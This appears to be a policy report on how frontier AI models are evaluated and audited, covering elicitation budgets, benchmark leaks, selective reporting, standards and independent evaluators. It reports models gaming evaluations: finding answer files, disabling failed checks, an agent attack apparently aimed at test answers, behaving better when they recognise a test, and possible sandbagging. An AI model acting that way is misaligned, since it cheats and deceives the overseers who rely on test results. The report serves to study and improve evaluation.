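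Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token cap stops a model on the hardest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter for a capability threshold. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete, and no model completed it with a cap below 30 million tokens.

A low token cap can also hide how fast models are improving, because newer models gain more from a large budget. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that time horizons rose about 60% more steeply when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A regulator that kept to the smaller budget for consistency would have underestimated both the models' ability and how fast it was growing.

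A larger inference compute budget raises scores on some benchmarks much more than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, ten times the usual budget raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, a budget several hundred times the usual one added 0.3 points. Evaluators therefore have to find the right budget for each test by experiment.

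Scores also depend on the rules for submitting answers. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and on most of the benchmarks they counted a task as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, resubmission raised scores by 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it did not. The relevant figure depends on the threat. A criminal attacking a hospital's network finds out at once whether a method has worked, but a novice who follows bad laboratory advice may not find out for weeks.

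According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match both the abilities of likely attackers and the way people will use the model. AISI is working on a more specific rule, a "minimum informative budget", which would be based on whether increasing a model's budget still lets it complete harder tasks. The hospital developer could apply this idea by repeating its test with ten hours per network instead of five. If the model still got into only 13 networks, the original time limit probably didn't lower the result much.

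#### Tuning on the test

Elicitation can also inflate a score. Suppose the hospital developer tries 20 differently worded prompts on the same 20 networks and reports the best result. If the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt, and the runs are independent, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one prompt will score 15 or more by luck.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, addressed this in *Best Practice* (2026). The paper draws on work from nine countries, including the UK and the United States, and from the EU. It advises evaluators to divide their tasks into three separate sets: a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final result. It calls failing to separate tuning from final testing one of the most common and consequential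 mistakes in elicitation.

The Network treats these percentages as a rule of thumb, and they suit large question sets better than long exercises. The hospital developer would have only four to six of its 20 networks left for the final test, too few for a precise estimate. It would do better to tune on a few inexpensive practice networks and keep all 20 for the final test.

### Leaked questions and faulty grading

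A model that has seen a test's answers during training can score well without having the ability the test measures. SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of AI programming, shows how this can happen even with a carefully made benchmark. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a set of 500 real software faults from public projects, each reviewed by experts. A model has to repair each fault, and a program then runs hidden checks on the repair. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

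The bugs and their fixes were already public, so developers had collected them along with other training data. To measure how much of this material models had retained, OpenAI had one model prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce some fixes or task descriptions in detail. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task after receiving only the task's ID number.

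OpenAI also found that the hidden checks often rejected correct work. It audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some checks required a particular function name that was not in the task description, and others tested for fixes that were not part of the described task.

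The flaw rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had often failed. But the 82 flawed tasks it found (59.4% of 138) make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that failed all 82 could score at most about 84%, however good it was at programming. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

The two faults did not cancel out, even though leaks raise scores and bad checks lower them. A model that has memorized the original repair can pass a check that wrongly rejects other correct solutions. As a result, scores increasingly measured how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes that the hidden check required.

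OpenAI created the benchmark, so its criticism of it is fairly credible. Epoch AI, an independent research group, now also labels the test "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The consequences go beyond marketing, because OpenAI tracks autonomous programming ability under its *Preparedness Framework*. In a test of dangerous abilities, a leak would tend to cause false alarms, and a developer could use any sign of a leak to challenge an adverse result.

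A model can also cheat during the test. According to the Network, it may search for the answers online, open a solution file left in the test environment, or disable a check that its work has failed. An extreme case was the attack on Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's agents were apparently after the answers to a cyber test.

The Network recommends that evaluators turn off internet access where the task does not need it, keep questions or answers private, and read the logs, especially of failed or odd runs. It also recommends comparing automatic marking with human marking on a sample. OpenAI adds that anyone who publishes a benchmark should protect it with a password, and that developers should filter out documents containing "canary strings", distinctive text that marks them as test material. It recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a temporary replacement. OpenAI found leaks there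 too, but they were rarer and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory.

### Models that recognise tests

Test scenarios often look artificial. A simulated company may have oddly tidy files, or an easy opportunity for wrongdoing may appear at just the right moment. Recent system cards report signs that models sometimes recognise such situations as tests. Models that do may behave better than they would elsewhere.

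Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 10% of the situations it treats as real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the testers will observe a rate of 2%. Running more tests of the same kind would make that figure more precise but would not correct it. If the model recognised every test, the testers would observe no forbidden actions, just as they would with a safe model.

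When a model recognises that it is being tested, this undermines reassuring results much more than alarming ones. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it has the skill, whether or not it recognised the simulation. A propensity result depends more on whether the model recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the security infrastructure that OpenAI used as bait, but this is reassuring only to the extent that Astra treated the bait as real.

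The concern in capability evaluations is that models might sandbag, or deliberately perform worse than they can. AISI found that models can sometimes do this when testers prompt them to. This doesn't show that they do it unprompted, and low scores in ordinary evaluations may have other causes, such as a small budget.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for clearer reporting of AI evaluations, cites Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests as a warning. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected official tests and reduced the car's emissions during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent check for AI would be to compare test results with records of real use. Unlike Volkswagen's software, however, a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

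The standards help less with models recognising tests than with the other distortions. The Network asks evaluators to report any case where a model states that it is being tested, and to discuss how this could have affected the result. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and regards measuring this as an open research problem. An evaluator can get some evidence by running the same scenario with and without the obvious clues that it is a test. If bad behaviour is more common without them, the original result was too favourable. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may still have recognised the test from the remaining clues.

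### Selective reporting

A developer can mislead readers with accurate numbers by running an evaluation several times and publishing only the lowest score. Suppose the hospital model's true success rate is 65% and the developer's threshold is still ten networks out of 20. A single run has about a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold. If the developer does five independent runs, the chance that the lowest score is below the threshold rises to about 24%.

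Developers can also distort results by choosing which version of a model to report on. McCaslin and colleagues point to developers that report results only for a model with its safeguards on, which can make it look less dangerous than it would be once someone jailbreaks it. Outside safety testing, companies have also tried many variants of a model on a popular benchmark, or compared their product with a competitor's outdated scores.

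The choice of test format can unintentionally hide a change in ability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) discusses OpenAI's report on o3, which included results from the Virology Capabilities Test in a format with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later tested both models in a harder format that required them to identify every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. This is better evidence of how much the format matters than of concealment, because SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format when OpenAI released its report.

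Leaving out a comparison can be just as misleading. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version of the test, so that comparison favors the model.

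STREAM is a checklist meant to expose such choices. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and so far it covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. It asks a developer to state, among other things:

- which version of the model it tested, and with which safeguards active
- how it elicited the model's abilities, and how many runs it did
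- how uncertain the scores are, and how human experts performed
- what result would have changed its conclusion, and whether it fixed this in advance

Reed and colleagues, who all helped to write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only ever partly met, and seven were not met by any. No report fully described its elicitation, gave a sample question or stated concretely what would have proved its conclusion wrong. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so typical practice was probably worse. But the companies wrote them before STREAM existed, and their reporting may have improved since.

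The checklist measures only how well a developer describes the tests it reports, so it doesn't reveal runs that the company never mentions. Preregistration deals with this better. Evaluators write down their tests, methods and draft report before they get access to the model, which the Network's document describes as best practice. If the hospital developer had filed a plan for a single run with an outside body, it could not have quietly chosen the lowest of five results.

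STREAM suggests that when details would help criminals, the developer should give them in full to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in its report. Readers still couldn't check the details themselves, but they would be trusting an organisation with less reason than the developer to hide them.

### What fills the gap in Article 55

In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue that Article 55's undefined "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" leave providers to define their own duty while experts still disagree about how to evaluate models. At the end of 2026, several documents partly fill the gap:

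| Document | What it asks for | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Valid and reproducible evaluations, with state-of-the-art elicitation | Companies that have signed the Code; others may show compliance in another way |
| NIST AI 800-2, a US draft from January 2026 | Good practice in choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results | Nobody |
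| International Network's *Best Practice*, July 2026 | Separate tuning and final tests, full logs, and reports of any recognition of the test | Nobody |
| European harmonised standards, in preparation | Risk management, logging, accuracy and other requirements for high-risk AI systems | Nobody, but following them brings a legal presumption of compliance |
| STREAM, 2025 | Fuller public reporting of chemical and biological benchmarks | Nobody |

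CAISI wrote the American document, and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary and preliminary. The Network was still citing the draft in July, and no final version appears to have followed.

Both documents are about automated tests, which are the cheapest kind. The Network explicitly leaves out safeguard and propensity evaluations, human uplift studies and agent tasks, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. It therefore gives the least guidance on the evaluations that a regulator would most want to rely on, such as Zero Energy or the hospital test. It also does not cover how to interpret results, such as whether 13 successes out of 20 cross a threshold.

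The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies for harmonised standards in ten areas, according to its *General FAQ*. The work focuses on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and none of the ten areas is testing general-purpose models for dangerous abilities. Article 40 of the EU's AI Act does allow for standards on general-purpose models, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. The best-known international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, would not fill the gap, because it describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. The Commission considers that its aims do not match even the Act's rules on quality management.

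A company that met a harmonised standard would be presumed to comply with the law, and the authorities would have to prove otherwise. A good standard for Article 55 would give developers certainty, but a weak or outdated one would protect a company that had followed it and still missed a dangerous ability in its model.

Voluntary guidance could still matter in a case under Article 55 because it is evidence of the state of the art at the time. Suppose the hospital developer had tuned its prompts on the same 20 networks it used for its reported results. The AI Office could point to a document, from a network that includes the EU, that describes this as a serious mistake. The developer could reply that the document is optional and was not written for agent tasks, but the Office would still be in a stronger position than if it had to rely on its own experts' opinions.

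The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognises that signatories will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with a less advanced one. This exception is sensible for weak models, which do not need months of testing. But a model's failure on a test is poor evidence that it lacks an ability, so a company should rarely be able to use a less advanced test to rule out a risk conclusively in a leading model.

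American developers have more freedom. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches national and international standards, but doesn't require the company to adopt any. A developer could probably meet this requirement by explaining that it had read NIST's draft and chose to use its own methods instead.

### Fixed tests or flexible standards

A rule that names a test and a pass mark would be the easiest to enforce. The AI Office could check whether a company had run the test and what it scored, without having to argue about the state of the art. The public could also compare developers, which is difficult when each company picks its own tests.

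The main objection is that tests go out of date quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's AI Index that tests meant to be challenging for years are "saturated in months", meaning that the leading models all score too high for the test to tell them apart. AISI has had this problem with its own set of short cyber tasks. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest ones, which take a person up to 12 hours, so AISI could not tell how much further the models' abilities went. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months from publication to OpenAI's announcement. Many laws take longer than that to come into effect, so a law that named the test in August 2024 could have been out of date before it applied.

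Developers can also train a model for a fixed test. They have a reason to train it on the questions if a high score wins customers. When a high score would instead trigger expensive duties, they could train the model to fail or refuse those questions while leaving closely related abilities intact. A regulator could not then judge the model's danger from its low score, even though the score accurately reflected its answers on the test.

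Testing every model under identical conditions is not always fair or informative, because a prompt that works well with one company's model can make another's appear less capable than it is. The Network recommends scoring every model the same way, but accepts that prompts may need to differ when the aim is to find the most a model can do.

El Filali and Bedar think these problems explain why regulators have avoided technical detail, since prescriptive rules would be fragile and soon obsolete. A flexible phrase such as "state of the art" can cover new methods without new legislation, but in a dispute a company can argue that a better method was still experimental on the day it ran its test. As a partial solution, the people who drafted the Code's safety chapter asked the AI Office, in a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, to issue continuing guidance on how to comply as the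 technology develops. Companies would then know what the Office currently expected, and the Office could change its expectations without waiting for the legislature.

Regulators can also avoid some of the conflict by standardizing the testing procedure without prescribing the test questions. They could require every developer to raise the budget until the results level off, keep tuning tasks separate from final ones, register the plan in advance and retain the full logs. These rules would have remained useful after SWE-bench Verified became obsolete, and an inspector could check compliance with each of them against records. They would make bad testing easier to detect, but they would not make different companies' scores comparable. The AI Office would still need some common tests to compare companies, and it could replace those tests every year or so.

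### Public or secret tests

Keeping the questions secret is the most direct protection against leaks and training for the test. OpenAI drew this lesson from SWE-bench Verified and now favours tests that experts write privately, despite the expense. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports on a similar NIST programme, which tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

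The same benchmark also provides the best argument against keeping tests secret. OpenAI's engineers discovered that the hidden checks were rejecting correct repairs because they could read both the tasks and the checks. If a government had run SWE-bench Verified as a secret test, developers would have seen only a disappointing score and could not have shown that the marking was at fault. Three experts had already reviewed each task in the original set, so a careful government body could easily make the same mistakes.

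This matters most when a penalty depends on the result. A company that faces a fine over a secret test cannot tell whether the questions were realistic or the answers were marked correctly, and a court would have difficulty checking. The public has a similar problem. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave a score on 33 private questions about biological weapons, but Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the questions required planning or just the recall of facts.

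Test questions are also hard to keep secret. A developer that hosts the model can record them, unless the regulator can make the developer switch off logging, as the Commission can. Each use of a secret test adds to the risk of exposure, so a test that a regulator runs on every new model will need new questions regularly.

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by publishing its method, its marking rules and one sample question, as STREAM recommends for private tests, and keeping the rest confidential. It can also publish old questions when it replaces them, so that outsiders can check past results for errors. Neither step helps a company that is contesting a fine now. That company's own experts need to be able to read the questions and the marking under a duty of confidentiality, and the regulator should then stop using those questions on the company's models.

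## Access, pay and independence of outside evaluators

Most of the safeguards against distorted results need someone outside the developer to hold a test plan, read unpublished details or rerun the tests. Outsiders can do this only if they have enough access and no reason to go easy on the developer. In the European Union, the AI Office can compel access to a model, but nearly everyone else who examines an unreleased model does so on terms its developer has accepted, and sometimes with the developer's funding.

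### What an evaluator needs

Suppose the hospital developer invites an outside firm to check its model before release. If the firm receives only the customer version, it can judge the protected product but not the model's underlying ability. To measure that ability, it needs a version with the protections off and, ideally, permission to train the model further. Developers grant some early access. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside groups testing unfinished versions of its models since GPT-4, and lists autonomy, deception and cyber offence among the areas they examined in GPT-5.

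The firm also needs internal records. Without them, it can't tell whether the developer ran its own test five times and reported the lowest score, or whether staff are using a more dangerous model that no customer has seen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting mistake an "abstraction error", in which an auditor is right about what it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, a developer can change the risk without changing the model, by adding a tool or loosening a filter, so last month's audit may no longer describe the current product. An auditor may also find that a public service is secure even though thieves could reach the model's weights through a poorly defended research server.

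Short deadlines particularly weaken findings of no danger. If each run takes more than 15 hours, as in Zero Energy, an evaluator with five days and capacity for one run at a time can finish at most seven. A model with a 20% chance of success on each run would fail all seven about 21% of the time. More computing capacity would allow more runs, but skilled people would still need time to design the test and read the logs.

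If the developer picks the tests, the finding may be accurate but irrelevant. The hospital developer could invite the firm to attack networks but exclude deceptive emails from the agreed scope. Readers of the report would need to know who set that scope and why. An evaluator that can change its tests when it notices something odd will also find problems that neither side anticipated when they signed the contract.

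Finally, a finding that the developer can suppress is of little use to the public. A regulator might still obtain the report by subpoena, but customers would see only the reports the developer chose to release. Even if those reports were accurate, they would understate how often evaluators find problems.

An evaluator that doesn't get everything it asked for has to decide what to report. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid outcome, so that a company can't pass by withholding records. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw an unfavourable inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors may do. This is fair if the company could easily have supplied the records under a confidentiality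 agreement, but harsh if it had a serious security reason and nobody offered a safe way to share them.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor saw and how far readers can rely on its conclusion. A high level does not mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could be highly confident that the company's safeguards are terrible. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

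| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off; the company's written statements | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
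| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the system's inner workings; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff from several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own evaluations, and the company followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | The company has disclosed every training run above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring tools; collusion among several parties |
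| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | In addition, tamper-evident records and hardware checks, with surprise inspections by separate teams | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for determined attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

When Brundage and colleagues published the scheme in January 2026, AAL-1 matched the best existing practice. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. AAL-4 needs technology that can prove what a computer chip has been doing, and they intend it for uses as demanding as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

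At AAL-1, an auditor could run its own break-in test on the hospital model, but would have to rely on the developer's account of the original test. At AAL-2, it could repeat part of the original test, search the logs for unreported runs, and check that the model it tested is the one customers use. It would still assume that the developer was not actively hiding a second model.

These differences matter most when a finding is reassuring, because a regulator then has to ask whether the auditor had the right version, enough time and honest answers. Only the higher levels address all three concerns.

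Deeper audits also take longer. According to a count cited by Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a model about every two months, so an AAL-2 audit could end after the model's successor had been released. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the audit schedule to what changes, with occasional deep reviews of a company's management, a new review after each major release or incident, and automatic monitoring of the product. Findings would expire when an assumption behind them stopped being true.

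The scheme is still mostly a design. Nobody has shown experimentally that an AAL-2 audit catches more problems than an AAL-1 audit of the same company, although it probably does. Several contributors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain business or influence if developers adopted the scheme. These contributors also know better than most people what developers currently refuse to show outside evaluators.

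### The AEF-1 conditions

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, introduced AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. One rule, which Kalkar and colleagues endorse, bars individuals from an evaluation if they or an immediate family member hold direct equity in the company.

AEF-1 sets minimum terms for an evaluation, whereas the assurance levels describe its depth. A three-week test could meet AEF-1 and still provide only limited assurance, while an auditor with years of full access would not meet AEF-1 if it owned shares in the company. Readers need both, and a report could state them in two lines. At least four people contributed to both documents, so the two schemes are better seen as complementary than as rivals.

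Shared minimum conditions may also help evaluators bargain. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. An evaluator that alone insists on better terms may lose the work to a competitor that accepts worse ones. If several evaluators refuse anything below the same published conditions, the developer has fewer evaluators to choose from. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and a developer can still hire a firm that has not agreed to it.

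### How payment affects findings

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a financial reason to be lenient. Let *V* be the value of the next contract, *r* the chance of winning it after a favourable report and *s* the chance after an unfavourable one. Let *d* be the chance that somebody exposes a lenient report and *L* the auditor's loss if that happens. Leniency pays when

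(*r* − *s*) × *V* > *d* × *L*

Suppose the next contract is worth $500,000, and the auditor has a 90% chance of winning it after a good report but only 40% after a bad one. Leniency is worth an expected $250,000 to the auditor. If only 5% of lenient reports are ever discovered, the loss from discovery has to exceed $5 million to outweigh that gain. Many auditors are honest regardless, and a damaged reputation can cost a great deal. But companies choose their auditors, so the lenient ones tend to get more of the work.

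Letting companies shop around for evaluators makes this worse. If each of five evaluators independently has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, a company that can hire all five and publish whichever report it likes has about a 67% chance of getting at least one that clears the model. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

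#### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing these incentives works comes from pollution audits. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system.

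Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team repeated the measurements at randomly chosen plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than individual character. In response, plants also reduced their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations.

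In the formula, random assignment makes *r* equal to *s*, so leniency no longer wins business. Central payment prevents a plant from withholding the fee, and repeat checks raise *d*. The experiment introduced all of these together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central payment should not expect the same result.

#### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is much the same in AI, and an AI company may have far more money at stake in a favourable report than a textile plant does. The remedies are harder to copy because only a few companies build the most advanced models, few evaluators are qualified to test them, and most rules don't define a passing result, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a legal limit for each pollutant. With three competent evaluators, random assignment would send a developer back to the same one about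 a third of the time. That is still better than letting the developer choose, as long as its opinion of the last report doesn't affect the draw.

Repeat checks are harder for AI evaluations than for factory emissions, where a second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the two numbers. An AI evaluator can be lenient without reporting a false number, by choosing easy tasks, putting little effort into elicitation or wording the conclusion gently. A second team that just reruns the first team's test will confirm the score and miss the leniency. To catch it, the second team would have to design its own test and have the same access as the first, at a cost of perhaps several hundred thousand dollars. Checking a few evaluations at random would be affordable, and evaluators would not know in advance which ones would be checked.

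An evaluator that refuses all fees also still depends on the developer for access, and a developer can stop inviting an evaluator that embarrasses it. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers' staff share friends, career paths and ideas about which risks matter, and none of the Gujarat reforms would change that.

### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a way to pay independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. A law would make companies pay fees into a common fund, with larger fees for more complicated evaluations. A fund administrator would choose and pay the evaluator, and neither the companies nor the IVOs would have a role in governing the administrator. Similarly, public companies in the United States must already pay for the board that oversees their financial auditors.

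1. An IVO bids by submitting a plan that states its question, its methods, the version of the system and the evidence it needs.
2. An allocation committee rejects bids that lack the necessary expertise or security, and compares prices only among the rest.
3. If several bidders qualify, the committee rotates the work or holds an open competition. The company may object to a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but can't pick someone else.
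4. The fund pays as the IVO reaches agreed milestones, whatever it finds.

IVOs would earn nothing extra for finding more failures, because paying auditors for each fault gives them a reason to exaggerate. The fund would keep a reserve for repeat evaluations, which would serve the same purpose as Gujarat's repeat checks and which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. IVOs also could not sell a company advice on fixing the problems they found, a rule modelled on the limits that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed on financial auditors.

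The fund needs a law requiring developers to pay into it. Meta set up a trust with an initial $130 million to pay for its independent Oversight Board, but the board relies on Meta to keep topping up the trust. Even a compulsory fund would give its administrator a great deal of power. If the administrator favoured one school of thought about AI risk, every developer would get evaluators from that school. Bidding could also be too slow when a model is only weeks from release, so the administrator would probably need to approve plans and evaluators in advance. The fund would not by itself make developers give evaluators access, which the proposal leaves to a separate arbitration authority whose rulings would bind both sides.

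According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed a less centralised framework that would make large developers hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would use a rating and assignment system to prevent them from shopping around for evaluators. Hiring an evaluator creates a financial tie, so the proposal's value depends on whether the developer or the assignment system chooses the evaluator.

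### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which leading AI companies pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord gives no clear instructions on how these reviews should work.

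Access to a developer's internal systems could reveal things that no test of a finished product can. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which reported gaps that two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, found during three weeks of deep access.

#### Anthropic's arrangements

The consulting firm Accenture became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator on 18 September, with its AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to staff. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

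AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, though Anthropic thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that, at a minimum, an independent evaluator should not belong to an AI company, accept payment that depends on its findings, or do other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture has trouble meeting the last condition because, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes, it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. An unfavourable report could therefore put that business at risk as well as the evaluation contract. Accenture does know how businesses use AI, and it has enough staff to work on a scale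 that small nonprofits can't match.

METR's arrangement is stronger on both money and publication. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes six METR employees with office space, company computers and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. The METR employees may publish on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, also reports that the company has no veto.

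METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's claim that its models posed very low catastrophic risk through automating research. The review partly answers the critics, because METR published an unwelcome conclusion about a company that had given it confidential material, but one review isn't enough to tell whether METR would always be so blunt.

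#### OpenAI's pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different points in training. Each organisation has a separate task:

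- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions.
- Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

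Several of these assignments are narrow. thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* notes that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and that Transluce's first project lasts six weeks. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned down the offer.

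Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's "employee-like" access covers only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, which can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four outside evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

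Apollo's project resembles an AAL-2 audit in its length and the records it covers. But an AAL-2 auditor has to assume that the areas it samples are representative, and that assumption is weak if the company helps choose the sample. According to the same commentary, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A regulator has to establish this under SB 53, and an outside auditor with access to the deployment records could have settled much of the factual side of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

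### Disputes over publication

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that both companies had been seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

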